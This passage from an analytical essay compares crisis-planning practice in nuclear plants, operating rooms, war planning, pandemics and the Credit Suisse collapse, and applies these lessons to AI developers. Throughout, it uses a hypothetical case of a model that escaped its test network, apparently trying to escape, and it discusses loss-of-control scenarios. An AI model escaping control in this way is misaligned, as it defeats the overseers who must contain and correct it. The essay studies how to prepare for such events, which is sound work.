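Before the accident, a plant had a separate emergency procedure for each type of failure, such as a broken pipe. Operators had to work out what had happened before they could choose the right procedure. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the procedure relied on equipment that had also failed (Lochbaum 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*).

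The industry then moved to *symptom-based procedures*. Operators check a short list of conditions that must hold whatever has happened: the nuclear reaction is under control, water covers the core, heat is being removed, and the building is holding in the radiation. Each condition has a measurement with a safe range. If it leaves that range, the procedure sets out how to bring it back, with alternatives if the usual equipment doesn't work. The operators deal with the most urgent problem first and keep checking the others. They can look for the cause at the same time but don't have to find it before acting.

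At Three Mile Island, a useful symptom would have been how close the water was to boiling. At the plant's normal pressure, water boils at about 650 degrees Fahrenheit, so water at 580 degrees has a margin of 70. If the pressure falls to 1,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 567 degrees, so water at 580 degrees has no margin left. If the operators had followed a rule to keep the pumps running at full flow unless the margin was at least 50 degrees, they would have kept adding water, whatever the pressurizer level and whether or not they knew about the valve.

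This approach also makes planning manageable. If 20 parts of a plant can fail, a manual with a procedure for each individual failure and each pair of failures would need 210 procedures, and adding every group of three would bring the total to 1,350. But all these failures may threaten the same few things, so a much shorter manual can cover most of them, including some its writers never thought of.

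However, two accidents with the same symptoms can need different responses, as *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* notes in an early assessment of the new approach. The Point Lepreau plant in Canada kept both kinds of procedure. Its operators use a specific procedure if they recognise the cause and a symptom-based one if safety measurements leave their limits, as Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*. Operators also need working instruments to track symptoms, and those at Fukushima lost most of theirs in 2011. Nobody has been able to run the same accident with both the old and new procedures, so the case for the change rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

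The company in the Friday case has the same problem as the operators, because it doesn't know why its model left the test network. A plan organised by cause might have separate pages for a faulty script, a stolen password and a model that was trying to escape. A symptom-based plan would have staff check whether the model is still running, which machines it can reach and whether the logs are safe, with an action for each answer. Staff could carry out this plan on Friday evening. It would help less with the decision about a six-week halt, because that decision depends heavily on the cause.

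### Checklists in the operating room

Medicine has the best experimental evidence, because researchers can give the same simulated emergency to different teams. In a 2013 trial, Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. These included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest, according to NEJM Clinician. Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* describes the crises as events that staff seldom see but that require a rapid, coordinated response. Each team had checklists for half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps without a checklist and 6% with one, and every team did better with the checklists.

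Later trials confirmed that checklists help, but by very different amounts.

| Trial | Teams | Steps missed without a checklist | Steps missed with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and colleagues | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| Dryver, Forberg and colleagues (2021), in *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* | 41 | 61% | 14% |
| Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* | 80 | 60% | 51% |
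| Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* | 24 | 30% | 18% |

Dryver and colleagues tested teams during their normal shifts in four Swedish emergency departments. The teams treated a manikin simulating conditions, such as septic shock or poisoning, that did not respond to the usual first treatment. Almost all the teams ordered that treatment, with or without a checklist. But ten minutes into the simulation, teams without a checklist had almost stopped adding treatments, while teams with one were still adding them. The teams also made 15 dangerous or inappropriate interventions, 14 of them without a checklist. So the checklists helped most once people had run out of familiar responses, which is also when the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts trouble.

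But these teams had a large advantage over most people in a crisis, because the researchers made the diagnosis obvious and put the right checklist on a screen everyone could see. They also scored the teams on steps taken from the checklist. Dryver and colleagues admit that this may look circular, but argue that the steps reflect accepted medical advice. The trial shows that a good list helps people carry out a known response, but it doesn't test whether they can work out which response they need.

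Sellmann and colleagues gave teams of mostly junior doctors a folder of ten guides just before the exercise. The teams had to choose which guide to use, and the benefit was much smaller. They ignored the folder in 41 of 120 scenarios and picked the wrong guide in another five, usually because they had misread the patient's heart rhythm. Teams with the wrong guide did worse than teams with none, but the researchers automatically gave them zero points, so we can't tell from this result how much harm a wrong guide does. When the researchers counted only scenarios in which teams used the right guide, the share of missed steps fell to 43%.

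Having a checklist seems to matter more than how it is displayed. Ebnali Harari and colleagues also displayed checklists inside a headset, and teams using it missed 15% of the steps, only slightly fewer than with paper. The anaesthetists' heart readings suggested that the headset made them work harder mentally.

A review that combined 13 randomised trials of such aids in medical emergencies found that the share of missed steps fell from 43% to 11%. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. Another review, of aids for resuscitation, found only simulation studies, with no real patients. Professionals generally did better with the aids, but some studies of untrained helpers found undesirable effects.

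Completing more steps may not always help patients. *Impact of Checklist Implementation on Endotracheal Intubation‐Related Complications in Critically Ill Adults* compared patients before and after an intensive care unit introduced a checklist for inserting breathing tubes. Staff took one recommended precaution more often, but the study found no reduction in immediate complications. That checklist was for preparing a common procedure, so the result is weak evidence about rare crises. The World Health Organization's checklist for routine surgery has also had mixed results.

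### Plans of the form "if X, then Y"

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of advance decision, called an *implementation intention*, in which a person privately resolves, "If X happens, I will do Y." For example, someone who wants to exercise more might decide to run whenever she gets home before six. Linking the action to a specific cue is meant to help her notice the moment and act without debating it again.

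In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Plans worked better when people were strongly motivated, worded them explicitly as if-then statements and rehearsed them.

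These averages may be too high, because small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Some large field trials have found much weaker effects. When Milkman and colleagues (2011) prompted employees to write down the date and time of a planned flu vaccination, the share who got one rose from about 33% to 37%, an effect of roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to plan their visits and found no clear effect. Publication bias could explain part of the gap, but the field trials also used brief prompts and measured behaviour that many other things affect.

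Most of these plans help people do something they already want to do, such as eat better or get vaccinated. They would be less help to a chief executive who no longer wants to halt on Sunday.

### What a technology race lacks

Aviation experts had a record of 143,000 abandoned takeoffs, so they could compare the ones that ended badly and change the training. A long record doesn't guarantee learning, as the nine stuck valves show. But an AI developer might have to write its rule before anyone has seen the kind of escape it covers. Without a record, the developer can't tell whether its trigger is set too low or too high.

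The medical trials also relied on broad agreement about the right treatment. Doctors know how to treat a severe allergic reaction, so a checklist can remind a frightened team of the steps. Nobody has comparable proven steps for deciding whether to halt the training of an escaped model.

The members of a flight crew mostly share the same interests. Both pilots want to land safely, and they are in the same aircraft as the passengers. In the Friday case, the engineers may want to stop, the investors may want to continue and the government may want control, and remembering the plan better won't settle that conflict.

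Calculating V1 also doesn't affect the runway, whereas a rival that learns what would make the company halt could try to cause it. And an airline loses much less by stopping, because a flight that turns back from the runway might lose a few hours and the airline's competitors have to follow similar safety rules.

A developer can still rehearse for a crisis, as these fields do. It could stage an unannounced escape with a harmless program late on a Friday and time how long staff take to disconnect it and save the logs. Half the teams could use the written plan while the others worked from memory, as in the medical trials. This would show whether the plan helps with the shutdown, and staff could repeat the exercise until they did it well. Rehearsing the decision to stay shut down would be much harder, since everyone would know that no real rival was catching up.

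## How firmly should a plan bind if the crisis may not be the one foreseen?

Pilots can rehearse an engine failure because they know what one looks like, but people who plan for a crisis in a technology race have to guess, and may guess wrong. If their plan binds them tightly, they may carry it out in a crisis it doesn't fit, though they may drop a looser plan as soon as it requires a sacrifice.

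### Germany's mobilisation in 1914

In late July 1914, Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia, and Russia began to mobilise to support Serbia. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and the German army had one plan for a war with Russia. It would send most of its troops west, defeat Russia's ally France in a rapid campaign through Belgium, and then turn on Russia. At 5 p.m. on 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the army to mobilise.

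Soon afterwards, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, reporting that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, appeared to be offering to keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser was delighted and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, that the whole army would simply march east. Moltke recalled answering that this was impossible. He said that deploying a million men took a full year of hard work to plan, and that the plan couldn't be changed once it was settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he warned, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food.

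They compromised. The deployment would go ahead as planned, and Moltke would then move as many troops east as the Kaiser wanted. But the plan also sent a division into neutral Luxembourg on the first day to secure its railways, and the chancellor objected that this would threaten France and ruin the British offer. The Kaiser ordered the division to stay out. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written order. At eleven that night, the Kaiser showed him a telegram from the British king, who knew of no such guarantee. According to HistoryNet, Grey had spoken vaguely and the Germans had misinterpreted him. The Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked, and the troops entered Luxembourg.

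Moltke wrote this account from memory while he was ill, and he had a reputation to defend. His objections were partly strategic. France was already mobilising, and he had never believed it would stay neutral while Germany fought Russia. The General Staff had kept a separate plan for a large deployment in the east but stopped updating it in 1913. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway section before the war, later argued that the railways could have carried four of the seven armies east by mid-August. If the army could not turn east on 1 August, that was partly because its planners had decided in peacetime which plan to keep ready.

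The western plan was also old. Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, set it out in a memorandum of December 1905, just after Japan had defeated Russia. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019) explains that he could consider sending the entire army against France only because Russia was weak then. Moltke changed parts of the plan and doubted that it would bring a quick victory, but he may have kept its main idea because he had nothing better.

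The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outbreak of war in 1914 "war by timetable". In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate whether military schedules dragged unwilling politicians into war. Marc Trachtenberg doubts it, and finds it astonishing how little attention any government gave to the terms of a possible settlement. He accepts that Russia's mobilisation cut the diplomacy short, but points out that governments had begun to look for a compromise only because military preparations made war seem likely. He adds that the timetable story excuses the politicians. Another contributor, Dale Copeland, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated settlement, in which case a more flexible timetable would not have prevented war. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* describes another view, that the alliances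 caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst.

The evidence from 1 August supports a narrower claim, that the plan left Germany unable to fight Russia without also threatening France and would have made it hard for German leaders to accept even a genuine British offer.

### One plan for nuclear war

The first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan or SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. President Kennedy heard its details that September in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare, not in what they would attack. Under the first option, 1,004 bombers and missiles would leave at once with 1,685 weapons. Under the last, 2,244 bombers and missiles would carry 3,267 weapons after at least 14 hours of preparation.

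Kennedy could hold back most of the strikes on Eastern Europe, and in principle he could order the forces not to attack cities directly. But the briefing warned of "grave risks" if he carried out only part of the plan, and nobody could rework it quickly once he had given the order. China would come under attack even if it had stayed out of the war (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). President Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him, according to the National Security Archive.

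The planners had serious reasons for this rigidity. Later waves of bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy the air defences in their path. Soviet missiles might destroy any weapons the president held back. After a surprise attack had wrecked communications, surviving commanders would need simple orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that too many options would cause confusion at the worst possible time.

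In the summer of 1961, however, the White House was worried about a confrontation over West Berlin, which might begin with a few divisions of troops on a road. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, argued that SIOP-62 didn't suit such a crisis. Major William Smith's summary of Kaysen's memo, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), describes SIOP-62 as "a rigid, all-purpose plan". Kaysen sketched a much smaller first strike on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. It needed 41 bombers to reach their first targets within 15 minutes, or 55 to allow for losses. He thought it would probably kill between half a million and a million people.

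His alternative depended on doubtful assumptions, including that Soviet radar would miss low-flying aircraft. It also shows that flexibility has drawbacks. A president with a smaller option might be more willing to use it, and according to Smith's summary, the military feared that an enemy who knew about American flexibility would be less afraid to attack.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that SIOP-62 was far better than anything before it. Its successor, in force during the Cuban Missile Crisis, had five main attack options, all of them massive. Burr (2007) recounts in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that presidents did not get limited options until the late 1970s or early 1980s.

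### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators, and at some of the reactors it also disabled the batteries that powered the instruments and controls.

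TEPCO's procedures for a severe accident relied on that electricity. Workers carried batteries from cars into the control room to get readings, and went into the dark reactor buildings to open valves by hand. In 1990, Japanese regulators had told plant designers that they didn't need to consider a long loss of all power, because someone would soon repair the grid or the generators, which proved impossible after the tsunami.

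A crisis can be missing from an organisation's plan even though someone there has foreseen it. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could rise to more than 15 metres at the Fukushima site. According to BBC News' *Fukushima report*, a parliamentary panel concluded that an event like the Fukushima disaster should have been predicted and planned for. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations also criticised the measures against tsunamis and severe accidents.

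### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Before COVID-19, the British government regarded pandemic influenza as one of the gravest risks to the country. In its 2017 risk register, the government estimated that a flu pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It expected a new infectious disease other than flu to cause several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

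The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered flu. Planners had assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the illness and deaths. They gave little thought to preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing, border controls or lockdowns. The inquiry found that ministers and officials virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as the pandemic arrived, and had to invent those measures in a hurry.

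*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the planners had not anticipated the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. Some of the flu work was still useful. For example, officials had drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, and they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act within weeks.

Unlike Moltke, British leaders were free to drop their plan, and they did. So a plan for the wrong crisis can do harm even if it binds no one, because people who believe they are prepared may not build what a different crisis would require.

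### When a rigid plan is worth having

The worked example in the section on single decision-makers compared a good rule, which loses 28 per crisis, with improvisation, which loses 52. It assumed that every crisis was one of the two types the company had written the rule for. Suppose that a share *u* of crises are of a kind nobody foresaw, and that following the rule in one of these loses 100.

A company that always follows the rule then has an expected loss of 28(1 − *u*) + 100*u*, or 28 + 72*u*. Improvising has an expected loss of 52, so the rule is better only if *u* is below one third. The rule's expected loss is 42.4 if one crisis in five is unforeseen, and 64 if half are.

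An escape clause gives the company a third possibility. Suppose its leaders override the rule, and improvise instead, in a share *r* of unforeseen crises, where they are right to do so. Each of these overrides saves 48, the difference between 100 and 52. But they also override it in a share *f* of foreseen crises, where they should have followed it, and each of these mistakes costs 24. The clause helps if 48*ur* is greater than 24(1 − *u*)*f*, which simplifies to:

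2*ur* > (1 − *u*)*f*

The table shows the expected loss when leaders recognise half of the unforeseen crises. Disciplined leaders wrongly override the rule in 10% of foreseen crises, and undisciplined ones in 60%.

| Share of crises unforeseen | No override | Disciplined leaders | Undisciplined leaders | Improvisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.6 | 32.7 | 44.1 | 52 |
| 20% | 42.4 | 39.5 | 49.1 | 52 |
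| 50% | 64 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 52 |

If nearly all crises are foreseen, even disciplined leaders do slightly better without an escape clause, because they have few good occasions to use it. If 20% of crises are unforeseen, the clause helps as long as leaders misuse it in fewer than a quarter of the foreseen ones.

Nobody can measure *u*, and planners will probably underestimate it, because they can't list the crises they haven't imagined. The calculation also assumes that people improvise equally well in foreseen and unforeseen crises. They may do worse in an unforeseen one, which would make overriding the plan less valuable.

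A company has more influence over *r* and *f*. It could write down the assumptions its plan depends on, so that staff can check them when the crisis comes. Moltke's plan assumed that France would fight, SIOP-62 that any nuclear war would be total, Fukushima's procedures that the plant would have electricity, and the British strategy that nobody could contain the virus. Checking assumptions like these is much easier than judging whether a crisis is "exceptional". The company could also let someone other than the chief executive decide whether the assumptions have failed, because a chief executive is most tempted to override the plan when the company has a lot to lose by following it. AI developers have put escape clauses in their own safety policies, and a later section examines the results.

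### Commitment against flexibility

A plan can also leave some choices open and forbid others. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, examines which choices to forbid. In its model, a person divides her money between spending now and saving. She knows she will later learn how much she needs to spend, which is a reason to keep her options open. But she also knows she will be tempted to spend too much, and nobody else can check whether her need is real.

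They showed that, under certain conditions on how her needs vary, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving. She can save more than the minimum but never less, however urgent her need appears. The minimum sometimes stops her from spending when her need is real. But it affects her only when she wants to spend the most, which is when temptation is most likely to have pushed her too far.

A simplified calculation applies the idea to the Friday case. Suppose the right length for a pause is equally likely to be anything from two to ten weeks. Only the chief executive will know the right length, but she will want to restart a certain number of weeks too early, and that number is her bias. The loss is the square of the error in weeks, so a pause two weeks too short or too long gives a loss of 4.

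| Her bias | Loss if she is free to choose | Loss from a fixed six-week pause | Best minimum pause | Loss with that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 weeks | 0.8 |
| 2 weeks | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4 weeks | 2.7 |
| 3 weeks | 8.7 | 5.3 | 5 weeks | 4.5 |
| 4 weeks | 14.3 | 5.3 | 6 weeks | 5.3 |

If her bias is two weeks, the best rule is a minimum pause of four weeks. She then pauses for exactly four weeks whenever the right length is six or less, and chooses for herself when it is longer. The minimum rises as her bias grows, and once her bias reaches four weeks, the rule leaves her no freedom. A company should therefore bind its future leaders tightly if it trusts them only a little, and leave them more room if it expects to learn a lot during the crisis.

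The result depends on nobody else being able to see the facts. If an auditor could confirm that a faulty script caused the escape, the company would do better to write an exception for such cases into the rule. The result also depends on knowing the direction of the bias. A minimum would not help if the chief executive panicked and kept everything switched off for a year.

### Where to set the trigger

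A company that adopts an if-then commitment has to decide how much evidence of danger should set it off. Let *F* be the cost of acting when there was no danger, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there was. If the probability of danger is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. The company should act when the second is larger, which happens when:

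*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

With *F* = 10 and *M* = 190, the threshold is 10/200, or 5%. At that probability, both choices have an expected loss of 9.5. If *M* were 990, the threshold would be 1%.

If a close rival raises the loss caused by a needless halt from 10 to 40, the formula raises the company's threshold from 5% to about 17%, although the danger is the same. A trigger that a company sets for itself may also be much too high for everyone else, because the threshold depends on whose losses are counted. If a disaster would mean a loss of 190 for the company but 1,990 for the whole world, the company's own threshold is 5%, while the right one for the world is 0.5%.

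Engineers can't observe a probability, so they have to estimate it from signs they can observe. Suppose 1% of new models are dangerous, and a test gives a warning for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A model that sets off the warning has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 5% threshold, so the company should halt. If the test gave false warnings for 20% of safe models, the chance would be about 4% and the company should carry on.

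In the first case, eleven out of twelve halts will turn out to be unnecessary. The rule is still a good one, but after three or four false alarms it will look foolish, and the people who have to follow it will want to change it. They will find it easier to keep the rule if everyone understood in advance how often it would be wrong.

The other difficulty is disagreement. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people may argue about where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, and that such arguments can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. Agreeing on *F* and *M* beforehand at least leaves fewer numbers to argue about during the crisis.

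People can also agree more easily on a trigger before they know whom it will hurt. Suppose two developers face a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 95. Under the rule, the first developer to build a model that sets off the trigger would have to halt. It would lose 10 by halting, but the halt would prevent the disaster, which is worth 9.5 to each developer. Once they know which developer has to halt, that developer would be 0.5 worse off under the rule and will refuse. But if each is equally likely to have to halt, each expects to lose only 5 from halting and to gain 4.5 overall, so both should accept the rule.

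Like an early deal to share the prize of a race, this agreement would need a commitment device, because the developer that has to halt will wish it had never agreed.

### Waiting to learn more

The formula assumes that the company must act now or never. Often it can wait, which is valuable if it will learn something in the meantime and can't undo the action. Suppose the probability of danger is 10%, so that acting now has an expected cost of 9 and never acting has one of 19. A week of tests would show whether the danger is real. If a real danger has a 20% chance of causing the disaster during that week, waiting has an expected cost of 10% × 20% × 190, or 3.8. The company should therefore wait, even though the probability of danger is twice the threshold for acting.

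If that chance were 60%, the loss from waiting would be 11.4 and the company should act at once. The two choices are equally good at about 47%. So a company has to ask what it will learn by waiting and what could go wrong in the meantime, rather than use uncertainty as a general excuse for delay.

A reversible action can be better than either. Suppose the company could suspend the model for a week at a loss of 2, run the tests, and decide about a longer halt afterward. It would lose less than by waiting with the model still running, and it would prevent a disaster during the tests. A company could therefore set a low threshold for a short suspension and a higher one for steps it can't undo, such as deleting the model. In a close race, though, even a short suspension may use up a lead the company can't win back.

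The company can also leave room in its commitments for new information. It could bind itself for six months at a time, or agree beforehand on what would make it revise its plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But a review during a crisis gives the chief executive another chance to get out of the commitment, so the company should schedule its reviews for quiet periods.

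### Preparing capabilities instead of scenarios

Planners can also make their preparations less dependent on a correct forecast. In *capability-based planning*, they identify the abilities they would need across many different crises and build those first. Defence and homeland security planners have worked this way for decades. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants are similar, since operators can use them without knowing what caused an accident.

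Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI crises in a pilot study published in August 2026. They argue that governments mostly rank risks by likelihood and prepare for the top ones, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Britain's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

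The researchers began with a library of just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. To avoid collecting only the scenarios that came most easily to mind, they described each class by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to match every combination. American officials had once based a list of national capabilities on 15 scenarios, and the list was skewed because 12 of them were about terrorism.

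They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system's deployment. For each scenario, a rater judged whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scored how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do to others. A government could use these ratings, for example, to favor capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or those that matter only in the worst ones.

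The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that governments would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 in advance. In loss-of-control scenarios, about 62% of the ratings were for capabilities that a government would need but could not improvise. The share was 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could do more.

They also found that a response to some loss-of-control scenarios would need as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If so, a government that prepares gradually might be little better off with most of them than with none. Even if each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. But these conclusions depend on the raters' judgement that each capability was indispensable, and in a real emergency people sometimes find a substitute that nobody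 had considered.

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most ways of sorting the ratings, but lower when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could start cheaply by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts they already have in AI companies and allied governments. Both would have been of some use to Britain's leaders in any pandemic.

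The researchers treat these results as tentative. They assigned the ratings themselves instead of consulting a large panel of experts, and a different team would have chosen different scenarios. They assessed what governments would need but not what any government already has. They also left out triggers, so a government that followed their method would know what to build but not when to use it.

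General capabilities also affect how firmly a plan should bind. Suppose that better tools and clearer authority reduced the loss from improvising from 52 to 40, in foreseen and unforeseen crises alike, but didn't change the losses from following the rule. The rigid rule would then beat improvisation only if fewer than one in six crises were unforeseen, instead of one in three. Wrongly overriding the rule would add 12 to the loss instead of 24, and rightly overriding it would reduce the loss by 60 instead of 48. A company whose staff can cut off any model within minutes, and trust their logs, can therefore use a looser plan than one whose staff can't.

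Such a list of capabilities can go out of date like any other plan. The American list, based on 15 scenarios from the mid-2000s, still shaped preparations long after the threats had changed.

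## Why do plans go unused when the crisis comes?

British leaders dropped their flu strategy in 2020 because it didn't fit the virus. Other plans go unused even though they cover the crisis. The people in charge may have found an option they like better, or they may never have accepted the plan. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask who owned the plan, who had to invoke it, what they stood to lose by invoking it, and what they did instead.

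### Credit Suisse

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted a way to deal with a giant bank's failure without wrecking the economy or spending taxpayers' money. The process is called *resolution*, and its main tool for global banks is the *bail-in*. Over a weekend, the authorities wipe out the shareholders and convert the bank's bonds into shares, so the bondholders become the new owners. The bank reopens on Monday with much less debt.

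The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, was responsible for the plan for Credit Suisse. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA had given the bank full marks for resolution planning only months before it collapsed. From the summer of 2022, FINMA prepared for a bail-in with American and British regulators. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central bankers, found that a resolution was ready on Sunday 19 March 2023. It would have converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds into equity, and the bank would have reopened with core capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets.

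The Swiss government instead used emergency law to arrange a merger between Credit Suisse and UBS, the country's other giant bank. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, whereas a resolution would have left them with nothing. The government denied shareholders of both banks a vote on the deal. It also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds.

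The authorities gave several reasons. Some American banks had just failed, and a bail-in might have spread the panic. American law would have treated converting bonds into shares as a sale, and US officials doubted that a bank could compile the required disclosures in a weekend. FINMA regarded resolution as a last resort in any case. According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to close a global bank.

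Their best reason was probably that a bail-in mainly fixes a shortage of capital. Credit Suisse still had more capital than the rules required. It was failing because its clients no longer trusted it and were withdrawing their money. The resolution would also have brought new managers and a loan facility of 100 billion francs, but nobody knew whether that would bring the clients back. A takeover by a bank the clients already trusted addressed the loss of trust more directly.

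A plan that will probably work can still lose this kind of comparison. Suppose a resolution costs 10 if it goes well and 510 if it sets off a wider crisis, while a merger costs 40 for certain. The resolution is better only if the chance of a wider crisis is below 6%, so an official who puts that chance at 3% will follow the plan, while one who puts it at 10% will choose the merger. Opinions did differ in this way. The Financial Stability Board notes that the Swiss central bank and finance ministry stressed the danger of a financial crisis, while most of the foreign officials and private institutions interviewed by a Swiss expert group thought it much less serious.

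Neither side is neutral. The Swiss authorities were defending their own decision, and the Financial Stability Board was reviewing a framework it had designed.

### Who could have said yes?

FINMA alone had the legal power to order a resolution. But a bank in resolution needs very large loans, and only the Swiss National Bank could provide them. The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) concludes that this gave the central bank a veto in practice, but finds no sign that the bank threatened to use it. The government also had to guarantee some of the loans. Switzerland had no permanent law for this, seven years after the Financial Stability Board had recommended one, so ministers had to use emergency powers.

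Ministers were poorly prepared to choose. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) reports that the previous finance minister, Ueli Maurer, briefed his colleagues without written documents in late 2022 because he feared leaks. He also had a special meeting on the bank cancelled. When he handed over to Keller-Sutter that December, he described the bank's situation as stable. The full cabinet did not hear what each option would cost until Saturday 18 March, and then only orally.

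By Sunday, officials had developed three options: the merger, a resolution and temporary public ownership. After 79 hearings, the committee couldn't establish which of the other two officials would have chosen if the merger talks had failed, and they appear not to have agreed on a fallback. But FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that it would have ordered the resolution. Both accounts could be accurate if FINMA was ready to act but the ministers whose guarantees it needed had not decided.

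The plan also left out the option the authorities later wanted, which was to sell the whole bank during a resolution. FINMA had prepared to rescue Credit Suisse as an independent bank, but had not actively planned for such a sale because it seemed too large and complex. In such a sale, shareholders would have lost everything before bondholders lost anything. The Financial Stability Board now advises authorities to prepare several tools and combinations of them.

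The merger calmed the markets, and UBS gave up the government's guarantee that August without using it. But a Swiss court later found that FINMA's order to write off the bonds had no legal basis, according to finews' *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*. The merger also left Switzerland without a second giant bank that could take over UBS. FINMA (2025) believes a bail-in of UBS would work, but says the bank's separate emergency plan for protecting essential services in Switzerland cannot yet be carried out.

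### The pandemic playbook

American officials had a plan for something like COVID-19. Civil servants wrote it for the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, after the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15. The *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* divides an outbreak into phases. One human case of a potential pandemic disease anywhere in the world counts as an "elevated threat", and several confirmed cases as a "credible threat". For each phase, it lists questions to ask, agencies to consult and decisions to consider. One question, quoted in The Independent, is whether healthcare workers have enough protective equipment. The playbook includes new coronaviruses among the diseases to worry about.

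China had confirmed dozens of cases by mid-January 2020, so the outbreak had reached the second phase before anyone found a case in the United States. On 31 January, the American government declared a public health emergency and restricted travel from China, both of which the playbook tells officials to consider at that point. But the government was slower with supplies. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) reports that if officials had followed the playbook, they would have started collecting masks and gloves by late January.

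Invoking the playbook would have taken very little effort, because it mostly involves holding meetings and answering questions. But that also made it easy to ignore. Its triggers start a discussion but don't require anyone to buy masks, so it is a contingency plan without an if-then commitment.

The pandemic playbook had also lost the officials who supported it. Officials of the outgoing Obama administration ran exercises on a pandemic-like situation during the handover, according to PBS's *Obama team left pandemic playbook for Trump administration, officials confirm*. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*, which summarises Politico's reporting, says that Tom Bossert, President Donald Trump's homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about the playbook in 2017. The next year, it says, national security adviser John Bolton forced Bossert out and disbanded the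 office that kept the playbook. White House press secretary Kayleigh McEnany disputed part of this account in a May 2020 briefing, saying that the office had become part of a larger one with the same number of experts on biological threats.
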